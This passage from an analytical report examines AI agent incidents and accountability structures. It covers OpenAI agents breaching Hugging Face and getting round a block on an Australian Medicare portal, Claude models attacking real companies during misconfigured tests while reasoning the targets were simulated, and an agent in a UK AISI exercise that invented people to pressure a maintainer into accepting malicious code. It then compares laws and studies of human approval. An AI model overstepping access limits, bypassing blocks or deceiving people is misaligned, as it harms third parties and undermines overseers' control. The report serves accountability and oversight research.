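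METR's work did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. There is therefore good independent evidence of how the agents behaved, but little about why people let the tests continue, so outsiders depend largely on OpenAI's own account of that.

METR has since argued for fuller investigations. As The Decoder reports, these would also examine whether training had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address its causes. METR acknowledges that such an investigation could take weeks or months, so it also sees value in narrower ones that establish basic facts quickly.

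### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had also asked an internal agent to research public medical spending. A statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked some of the agent's requests for information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent got around the block and reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

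The harm was small, but the public record is unusually detailed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released on 23 November.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent gains access | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 55 |
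| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 85 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 93 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 98 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 110 |

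The first 55 days were mainly a failure of monitoring, since OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. OpenAI then knew for 29 days before it told Services Australia, which was a failure of accountability. Midway through those 29 days, on 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report on Hugging Face and promised in it to clarify who decides about notifying affected parties, but it took another 15 days to notify the agency.

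When OpenAI reported the breach to the government, it wrote to an address for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and rated the incident low-impact, and nine days passed before the news reached the prime minister's office. A named contact on each side would probably have shortened this delay. The emails also show that the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement, so reporting it to the government did not ensure that the public would be told.

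Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the hearing that the company's response "was not good enough". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he explained that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first, but conceded that it should have informed those affected much sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter, so they contacted technical staff rather than ministers.

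Kwon conceded more about the response to the breach than about the decisions that made it possible. He called the breach accidental, and the hearing did not establish who at OpenAI had approved the agent's internet access or who should have been monitoring the agent. Chief executive Sam Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

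Early official statements were also too reassuring. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agent's contact with three other government websites seemed "entirely normal". The later timeline records that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which runs one of those three sites, before it turned to the Medicare portal. By October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five government websites.

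### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic began to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 runs and identifies six in which a Claude model broke into real systems. The six runs affected three organisations:

| Model | What happened | What the model did when the target appeared real |
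|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It attacked a company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of live data | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation, and continued |
| An unreleased research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

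All six runs took place in test environments from Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic told Claude in the instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and reports that neither knew the connection was open.

This resembles a responsibility gap, because each company had only partial control and neither knew about the open connection. But both could still be responsible under Thompson's argument that negligent ignorance is no excuse. An open connection is a predictable mistake in a test meant to be sealed, and either company could have checked for it before the first run or found it in the logs.

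Anthropic promised to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It took responsibility for the repairs without admitting that it alone was at fault. The company describes its approach as "blameless", meaning that investigators look for causes without punishing individuals. This may encourage staff to report mistakes, but it is less useful to the three organisations, which may want to know who should have checked the connection.

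Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, four days after the review began, and contacted the three organisations the same day. It could reach only two of them at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar points out that the earliest incident went undetected for roughly three months and that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would have caught it. Anthropic began the review only after a competitor's failure became public, although no victim had complained and the company calls the review proactive.

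Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. On 30 July, it considered them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, still describes an operational failure but adds two alignment problems. The models may have explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Whoever checks the test environment could prevent a repetition if the open connection were the only cause, but if the models contributed, the people who train them and approve them for testing share the responsibility. In a later assessment, Anthropic admits that its checks before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

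### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

*Incident Report* (2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. Unlike incident collections, it counts all the runs in the test, including those in which nothing went wrong. In 10 of the runs, AISI found a total of 19 actions outside the test's limits.

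| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer, who refused. AISI found no real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

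The overall share of 8% does not apply to agents in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection and switched off the developers' cyber filters. Some of its instructions wrongly implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution, and none told the agents not to manipulate people. A firm's invoice agent would normally be given a solvable task and operate under more safeguards.

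The runs also influenced each other, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions that one agent had left online. Most of the 19 actions belong to one sustained line of activity by a single agent, so they provide much less information than 19 independent events would. The difference between 21% and 3% suggests that Mythos 5 was more likely to misbehave in this exercise, but a few linked runs could exaggerate the difference.

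Anthropic's review found a share of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI's share is nearly 2,000 times as high. The reviews covered different tasks, models and kinds of internet access, and AISI counted attempts to deceive people as well as break-ins. Neither share would help a company predict how often its own agent will do harm.

AISI's experience is more informative about oversight. Nobody watched the agents in real time, and the unsanctioned actions went on from 25 to 28 July. AISI noticed them when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff then stopped every run within about an hour. The institute admits that it had accepted the risks of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider them quickly enough as models improved. But it ran no matching tests without open internet access, so its figures can't be used to distinguish the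 effect of that access from the effects of the model or the task.

### Harm without a role in the organisation

OpenAI's agents showed no sign of being embedded at Hugging Face. Nobody there depended on their output, and no work would have stopped without them. An agent can therefore do serious harm without being deeply embedded. This does not refute the embedding claim, which compares agents with equal autonomy and tools, but it does mean that a firm should not use embedding to decide which agents it can ignore. For example, if an engineer tries out a new invoice agent on a server connected to live systems, the agent needs an owner even if no department relies on it yet.

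The agents' embedding in the laboratory may have mattered more. OpenAI's research depended on the shared software service, and cybersecurity tests were routine. Responders traced the alert of 27 June to a known test, which may have made the activity look harmless. This is a guess, because OpenAI does not give it as the reason.

The breaches also raise the question of who is entitled to an explanation, a party Bovens calls the forum. OpenAI's repairs went through its internal Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees its safety practices. These bodies can question OpenAI's staff, but they don't represent Hugging Face or Australia's government.

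An organisation may not know that an unknown agent has broken into it, whereas a customer who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot knows which company to complain to. Accountability to outsiders therefore begins with a duty to tell them. If the invoice agent got into a supplier's records, its owner would need to inform the supplier as well as the firm's own finance director. The owner would need the authority to do so before the firm had all the facts.

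The number of known incidents also depends on how hard developers look. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide, and was spending over US$500,000 a day on its review when Kwon appeared at the hearing. A laboratory that doesn't search may report fewer incidents even if its agents are no safer.

The harmed organisations also have duties. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay, but Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government would also investigate why its own systems had missed the breach. Kwon's suggestion that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites is probably sound, but weak protection on the portal doesn't make the agency responsible for what OpenAI's agent did.

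### What the laboratories changed and what they promised

Each organisation described its response soon after the incidents, when much of the work was unfinished.

| Organisation | Done, by its own account | Planned or unfinished at the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (26 August) | Shut down the research model, removed the shared software service from the affected test environment, and extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning | Triggers for escalation, clear rights to pause an activity, and tools to halt tests across the company |
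| Anthropic (31 August) | Began to block escape attempts in internal cyber tests automatically, and asked outside testers to follow a set of practices | An independent review by METR, and practices for partners who use Mythos 5 |
| AISI (August) | Stopped the runs and contacted GitHub and others affected | Tighter internet controls, real-time monitoring, and an independent review by METR |

OpenAI's report lists the new escalation rules under "Changes made", although the company was still developing them. These rules matter most for formal responsibility, because the alert of 27 June reached people and they let the run continue. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but an earlier alert would have helped only if staff had then stopped the agents.

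Under a new rule, OpenAI expects the teams on call to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. On 27 June, the run had continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Anthropic relies less on the responder's judgement, because its new software blocks the suspicious action, ends the task and then alerts a person. The company has reason to do this, because it found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

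Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic for several weeks. The lengths are hard to compare because the pauses differed in scope. Anthropic's covered the higher-risk tasks on which it trains unreleased models, and most of this training had resumed by 31 August. In the same post, Anthropic describes moving about 150 product engineers to security and related work, but that effort began in April, so it was not a response to the disclosures.

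Outside investigators have played a smaller part than the announcements might suggest. For the four cases, these accounts include only one independent investigation with a published report, METR's visit to OpenAI, and it began after the harm. An evaluator based permanently inside the company, with access to security alerts, might have questioned the restart on 7 July, but she would have needed the right to take her concerns to someone with the power to stop the tests.

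OpenAI's promise to notify victims sooner has been tested once so far. Kwon told the hearing that the company had alerted the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. This is much faster than the 84 days in the Medicare case, but the alert came in the week before the hearing, when OpenAI had an especially strong reason to be prompt.

The Australian inquiry affected public knowledge more than the law. The government set up a taskforce, began to consider mandatory reporting of such incidents, and planned AI safety legislation for 2027. In November, a senator's request led to the release of the emails, which revealed the government's own nine-day delay as well as OpenAI's.

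## Do laws, guidance and disclosure follow these three properties?

Of the four examples here from the EU, Canada, Illinois and Singapore, only Singapore's voluntary guidance considers the autonomy, tool access and organisational embedding of an agent in use. The EU's AI Act bases duties on what people use a system for. Canada's rules for federal departments base them on how a decision affects the people it concerns, and an Illinois law bases them on the size of the company that develops the model. Australia has yet to decide which AI systems its planned safety law will cover.

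### The EU's AI Act

The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A system usually counts as high-risk because of its use, such as selecting job applicants or judging a person's creditworthiness. Autonomy matters only for systems in this class, whose oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. A hiring agent that rejects applicants on its own therefore needs stronger oversight than one that sorts them for a recruiter. An agent that pays suppliers falls outside the article, however autonomous it is, because paying invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

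This is because the article requires oversight to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and a payment to the wrong account normally poses none of these risks. The article does not mention tools or embedding either, although both could count towards "risks" or "context of use".

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The deployer must assign competent, trained people to oversee it, as an explainer by SAIG summarises. Under Article 26, which sets out this duty, the deployer must also give them the necessary authority and support. These people resemble named owners, but Article 26 does not make them answerable for the outcome.

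These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, such as lifts.

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk, including the model's level of autonomy, the tools it has access to, and its reach in the EU market. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

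These criteria describe a model, and the resulting duties fall on its provider. They give little information about a particular invoice agent, whose autonomy depends on whether the firm has switched off the clerk's confirmation. Reach also differs from embedding, because a model with 10,000 business customers may be a minor convenience for each of them, and one with a single customer may run that firm's entire accounts department.

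### Singapore's framework for agents

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. Singapore launched it at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, and it is now in version 1.5. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry's announcement, calls it the first of its kind in the world. Following it is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026) points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

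The framework treats risk as a combination of how likely a failure is and how severe it would be. Several of its risk factors correspond to the three properties:

| Property | Factor in the framework | What it affects | Riskier version of the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Whether the agent follows a set procedure or uses its own judgement | Likelihood | It decides which checks an invoice needs |
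| Tool access | Sensitive data, power to change records, range of actions | Severity | It can edit bank details |
| Tool access | Contact with external systems | Both | It reads emails from strangers |
| Embedding | Number and importance of the business processes it supports | Severity | Five departments rely on it |

The framework's risk factors also include the reversibility of the agent's actions, the complexity of the task, and whether an outside company provides the agent. Under the framework, autonomy matters because an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable and can make more kinds of mistake. The argument from expected losses gave a different reason, that fewer people are there to catch a mistake. An agent could be riskier in one way and not the other. If the invoice agent follows a fixed procedure all night without supervision, it may rarely make mistakes, but nobody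 will be there to catch them until morning.

IMDA does not weight the factors or set cut-offs, so each organisation decides how much risk it can accept. Two case studies in the framework show how differently companies do this. MSD, a pharmaceutical company, sorts its agents into five levels of agency, which reflect their permissions, data and human oversight. Low-level agents get a quick review, mid-level agents go through an impact assessment, and the highest-level agents need technical controls that enforce policy while the agent runs.

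Before Dayos, an automation company, let an agent handle internal IT requests, it asked how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now resolves 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

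Under Dayos's questions, the invoice agent would probably need approval for payments, because money is hard to recover. Under MSD's questions, it could move to a lighter review if the firm reduced the agent's permissions. Both companies described their own practice for the framework, and neither gave error rates from before and after adopting that practice. Dayos reports saving US$121,000 a year in software licences, but this figure does not measure safety.

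### Who is responsible under Singapore's framework?

IMDA illustrates how an organisation might divide responsibility among four groups. For the invoice agent, the finance director would authorise it to pay invoices and decide which data it may use. The product team would build, test and monitor it, and teach clerks how to use it. The security team would set minimum safeguards and try to break them. The clerks would attend training and report problems promptly.

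This division covers most of the work but doesn't put one person in charge of the agent. PwC Singapore fills that gap in its own case study by assigning a "use case owner" to an agent system that drafts internal reports. The owner remains accountable for responsible use and for ensuring that suitable people review the drafts.

The framework's advice on identity has a similar weakness. It recommends giving every agent a unique, verifiable identity in a central register so that the organisation can trace what each agent did. For accountability, it also recommends that each identity belong to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. But a supervising agent cannot be held accountable for a wrong payment, and the members of a department can blame each other. A firm that wants accountability should therefore trace each identity to a person, through any supervising agents or department.

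IMDA also advises that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. This would prevent a clerk who can't make payments from setting up an agent that can. It would not have prevented the Kiro outage at AWS, where the engineer's own permissions were too broad.

The framework recommends human approval for irreversible actions, such as payments, and for high-stakes ones, such as edits to sensitive data, which would include bank details. Elsewhere, IMDA describes arrangements in which an agent needs approval only for payments above a set amount. Under such an arrangement, the firm could let its agent pay a €40 stationery bill without approval.

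A payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, is the example most like the invoice agent. Before each monthly run, the human-resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and the maximum amount it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits and records the attempt. The director's authorisation is therefore specific, recent and enforceable, whereas most written approvals do not have all three properties. However, Terminal 3 sells this kind of technology, and the case study includes no results.

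### Canada's rules for automated decisions

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to assess the likely impact of an automated decision system before using it, publish the results, and apply safeguards that depend on them. The department completes a questionnaire, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels. The secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* distinguishes the levels mainly by how long a decision's effects last and whether they are reversible.

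| Level | Effect of the decision | Outside experts who review the system | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none, reversible and brief | None | The system |
| 2 | Moderate, probably reversible and short | At least one | The system |
| 3 | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | At least one | A person |
| 4 | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | At least two | A person |

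Refusing someone a day permit for a park would probably be near the bottom of this scale, and deporting someone near the top. The Government of Canada (2025) confirms in guidance for departments that expert review is compulsory from level 2 up.

Under the EU's AI Act, a more autonomous high-risk system needs more oversight, whereas in Canada the impact of the decision determines how much autonomy a department may allow. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the Canadian rules also cover systems that only assist an official who makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid them by having a person sign off. This matters because a busy official may accept nearly everything the system recommends.

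The directive does not apply to private firms, so it would cover the invoice agent only if a federal department used the agent, and perhaps not even then. The rules concern administrative decisions, which departments typically make when they serve individuals or businesses, and paying a supplier for office chairs is probably not a service to the supplier. If the same agent decided which small businesses got a grant, the directive would clearly cover it.

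The scale measures the effect on the recipient. For a supplier, a late payment is usually brief and reversible, so the agent might score at level 1 or 2 even if it were covered. A fraud that emptied the department's account could do enormous damage while having little effect on any one supplier.

The directive covers tools and embedding indirectly, because departments must review the assessment on a schedule and whenever a system's functionality or scope changes. Giving a system a new tool for editing bank details would change its functionality, and giving it a new group of users would probably change its scope.

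### Illinois and the size of the developer

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) places its heaviest duties on large developers of the most advanced AI models. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) puts the threshold at over US$500 million, which the software vendor Airia (2026) identifies as revenue. Airia adds that the models must also exceed a computing-power threshold.

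Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Act on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it draws heavily on laws in California and New York but goes further by requiring annual independent audits. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to be audited and to have a safety framework begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that a developer that first becomes large enough after the audit duties begin has 90 days before its own audit duty starts. The auditor must examine whether the developer complies with the Act and whether its internal controls are adequate to ensure compliance.

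A company that merely runs an invoice agent has no duties under this scheme, whatever the agent can do, though the developer of the underlying model may. Airia expects large developers to pass some of their obligations on to customers through contracts. This is plausible, but Airia has an interest in firms believing it.

One clear advantage of the trigger is that it does not depend on a product being on sale. According to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a safety framework must address, among other matters, risks from a developer's internal use of its models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests and served no customer, so a rule that covered only products on sale would have missed them. Airia also reports that the Act sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, but a breach that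 small might not count as an incident under the Act, which is about catastrophic risk.

The four schemes would treat the firm's invoice agent as follows:

| Scheme | What triggers duties or advice | Invoice agent at a private firm | If the firm drops the clerk's check and adds a tool for editing bank details |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Use | Not covered | Still not covered |
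| Singapore's framework | Autonomy, access, reversibility, importance of the work and other factors | Covered, but voluntary | Higher risk, so stronger limits and approval for payments |
| Canada's directive | Impact of a federal decision | Not covered | Still not covered (a department would have to reassess a covered system) |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer's size and model | Firm not covered | No change |

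None of the three binding schemes would require this firm to appoint an owner for the agent. Other law still applies to the firm. For example, a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot under ordinary negligence rules.

### Do developers of more autonomous agents disclose more?

Companies might publish more about safety as their agents become more autonomous, even if no law requires it. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, collected public information on 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. They recorded 45 facts about each agent, checked one another's entries and gave developers four weeks to correct them. Developers sent substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

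Eight of the 45 facts concern safety, including which risks the developer tested for, whether outsiders tested the agent, and whether it runs in a sealed environment. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. They rated autonomy on the five-level scale that Feng helped develop.

| Type of agent | Products | Usual autonomy level | Safety entries with no public information |
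|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 1 to 2 while a user designs them, often 3 to 5 in use | 69 of 104 (66%) |

Disclosure does not appear to rise with autonomy. Perplexity's browser agent Comet operates at autonomy levels 4 to 5, and the index found no safety evaluation specific to Comet and no outside testing. Claude Code, which ranges from level 1 to level 4, was the only product with information in all eight categories.

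There is little evidence of the opposite pattern either. Browser agents have the highest autonomy, but workflow agents have the largest gaps. There are only five browser agents, so a single product could shift their figure by 20 percentage points. Staufer and colleagues did not test the relationship directly. Many products also span several autonomy levels, so it is unclear which level should count.

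The type of developer probably explains more. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft published the most about safety, and they make several of the chat assistants. Companies that sell workflow agents tend to publish security certificates instead, and may share test results privately with customers. One of the eight safety categories is known incidents, so a product that has had no incidents could look less transparent than it is.

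Information about controls is also patchy. Developers document a way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Another four can run autonomously with no documented way to stop them. Some business platforms offer only a switch that stops every agent at once, which a firm might hesitate to use over one suspicious invoice.

Business platforms usually leave safeguards to the customer. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, ask for approval by default, but customers can let agents that start automatically run in the background without approval. Because HubSpot can't foresee every use, customers have to set their own limits, even though they can't inspect the model and developers publish least about this kind of agent. IMDA advises firms in this position to demand records of tool calls and narrowly limited credentials from the supplier, or to give the agent less sensitive work.

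Staufer and colleagues suggest that voluntary reporting is not enough and governments may need to require disclosure. Illinois's approach would close only part of the gap, because the developers it targets are largely those that already publish the most. The index covers only widely used, general-purpose products. An agent built only for invoices would not qualify, so these figures may not describe the software a finance department buys.

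### Why a legal trigger is not evidence of need

These schemes are not evidence for the three claims, because a trigger reflects what lawmakers or officials believed or valued when they wrote the rule. Singapore lists autonomy as a risk factor and the EU ties oversight to it, for example, but neither fact shows that autonomy increases the need for oversight.

The EU's reasons for requiring human oversight were partly ethical. *Human oversight of AI systems*, published by In Principle, traces the duty to respect for human autonomy, a principle in guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019. On this view, people should keep the leading role in decisions about people. Someone could support the duty for that reason even if human reviewers caught no errors, so the duty is not evidence that reviewers catch them.

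Thresholds and dates also reflect politics and administrative convenience. The EU postponed its rules for hiring systems on 27 July 2026, and some rules apply only when a developer's revenue exceeds US$500 million. Neither the postponement nor crossing the revenue threshold changes how dangerous a system is.

Governments borrow from each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. Illinois modelled much of its law on those of California and New York, so the three laws are closer to one judgement than three. Singapore's description of human involvement draws on the same autonomy scale as the index. Singapore's IMDA revised its framework after feedback from more than 60 companies, so the framework is a useful record of practitioners' concerns. But IMDA did not measure whether agents with more of the framework's risk factors cause more harm.

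### The case for each trigger

The impact of a decision is the trigger closest to the harm that oversight should prevent. It is also hard to evade, because adding a clerk who approves everything does not change how a refusal affects an applicant. Its weakness is that someone has to predict the harm. Drift's chatbot made no important decisions about anyone, so an assessment of its decisions would probably have rated it harmless, even though it held credentials for the sales records of hundreds of companies.

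Examining tool access would have drawn attention to those keys. Tool access is also relatively easy to check, since an auditor can list an agent's credentials without judging how it behaves. The list can be wrong, as it was for the OpenAI agents that found their own way out of a closed test. Such a list would also have revealed nothing about Air Canada's chatbot, which caused harm through what it said.

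An agent's level of autonomy is more useful for choosing the kind of oversight it needs, such as an approval step or a daily spending limit, than for deciding whether it needs rules at all. A firm can lower its agent's official autonomy by having a clerk approve its actions without checking them, and agents with little autonomy can still cause serious harm.

Only Singapore's framework explicitly includes embedding, perhaps because outsiders find it hard to observe. Embedding can deepen without any change to the agent, so it is a better reason to repeat an assessment than to require the first one. Canadian departments must similarly reassess a system when its scope changes.

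A developer's size is easy to verify and is a sensible trigger for rules about risks that arise inside a few laboratories. Such rules would not have covered Replit, whose agent deleted a customer's database, unless Replit also trained frontier models on a large scale. A firm knows how a system will be used before deploying it, and a trigger based on use works well where the purpose itself puts people's rights at stake. Neither trigger is much help to a firm that only wants to avoid paying the wrong supplier.

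Such a firm could combine the others. It would appoint an owner for the invoice agent because the agent can move money and change bank details, base its supervision on how long the agent runs alone, and review both decisions when another department starts to rely on the agent.

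## Do formal responsibility structures work?

A firm can give its invoice agent an owner, an approval step and a log, but it still has to find out whether these measures prevent wrong payments or help explain the ones that occur. Researchers have tested approval steps in experiments, but they have hardly studied whether naming an owner helps.

### How often people approve the wrong action

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each decision and allowed 40% of this overreach.

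Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would find helpful, but only seven let it publicly announce their trip. A clerk at a firm has less freedom, because a payment nobody ordered is wrong even if she likes the idea.

Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the overreach that the assistant asked about. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 40% approved by the group that was asked about each action, because people who had written "never" no longer saw those requests. But even counting everything the rules blocked, the rule-writing group stopped only 40% of the overreach, while the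 other group stopped 60%. The "never" rules stopped all 31 actions they covered. Yan later recruited extra people for the rule-writing group alone, so the comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one.

How well these structures work also depends on what people see before they decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is harmless, so a reviewer who sees only this last step has no reason to refuse.

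The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied how much the approval screen showed:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
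| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The summary may have helped further. Its estimated effect after adjustment was a reduction of about 8 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. The summary didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. In those cases, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests whether they had the log or the summary.

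These percentages probably overstate how well human reviewers perform in practice. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and each person made only 12 decisions. A clerk who sees one wrong payment in 100, day after day, has much less reason to stay alert.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without thinking after receiving too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents that worked on users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make the effect of the action clear. For example, approving a command to run a setup script authorises whatever code the script contains. The reports can't show how often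 automatic approval ends well, since users rarely report sessions in which nothing goes wrong.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they handle agents' requests. How closely the practitioners scrutinised a request depended on the risk of the action, but also on trust and time pressure. The researchers warn designers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue. For example, a clerk who has just approved 50 payments in a row might accept the software's offer to approve all similar ones in future because she is tired, and those payments would then go through without her review.

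They also recommend letting people refuse either a single action or an entire approach. Suppose a clerk refuses to let an agent email a salary file. Unless she can forbid sharing the file at all, the agent may ask to upload it somewhere instead, and she has to catch the same problem twice.

Showing people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In a third group in Yan's experiment, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. These participants saw little more than half as many prompts as the group asked about every action, but they still allowed 46% of the overreach. However, the decisions took only about two minutes in total, which is probably too short for fatigue to develop. An experiment over several weeks of ordinary work would be much more informative.

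### When decisions outnumber the people who can check them

Romanchuk and Bondar use the term "responsibility vacuum" for cases where an irreversible or costly decision goes ahead even though nobody has both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it. Capacity includes time, attention and access to the original evidence.

Suppose the invoice agent produces 400 payments a day, and a clerk needs three minutes to compare each with its invoice, purchase order and bank details. (These figures are invented.) Checking them all would take her 20 hours. If she does nothing else for eight hours, she can check 160. If she approves all 400 in that time, she has 72 seconds for each. If the agent's output grows to 4,000 payments a day, she has about seven seconds for each, and the firm would need 25 clerks to check them all properly.

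When such an approval goes wrong, people can shift the blame from one step to the next. The reviewer relied on the automated tests, and the tests relied on the agent's own report that it had finished. Everyone involved followed the procedure without understanding the decision.

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that once the workload passes a threshold, the reviewer abruptly stops examining decisions and relies on signals such as a passed test. They offer no data, and the decline could also be gradual, since a hurried clerk might still check the amounts while skipping the account numbers. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers who saw only a short description took a median of 16 seconds and still refused 45% of unsafe requests, so quick review has some value. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which code changes written partly by AI received fewer comments and reviews and were accepted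 faster than human ones. This fits Romanchuk and Bondar's argument, though the AI-assisted changes may also have been simpler.

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that more automated tests do not solve the problem, because a busy reviewer will rely on the tests instead of looking at the evidence. This is persuasive when she has to sign every decision. But if a test compares account numbers with a verified list and clears 300 of the 400 payments without her signature, she has almost five minutes for each of the remaining 100. Somebody else must be responsible for the test, because no person looks at the payments it clears.

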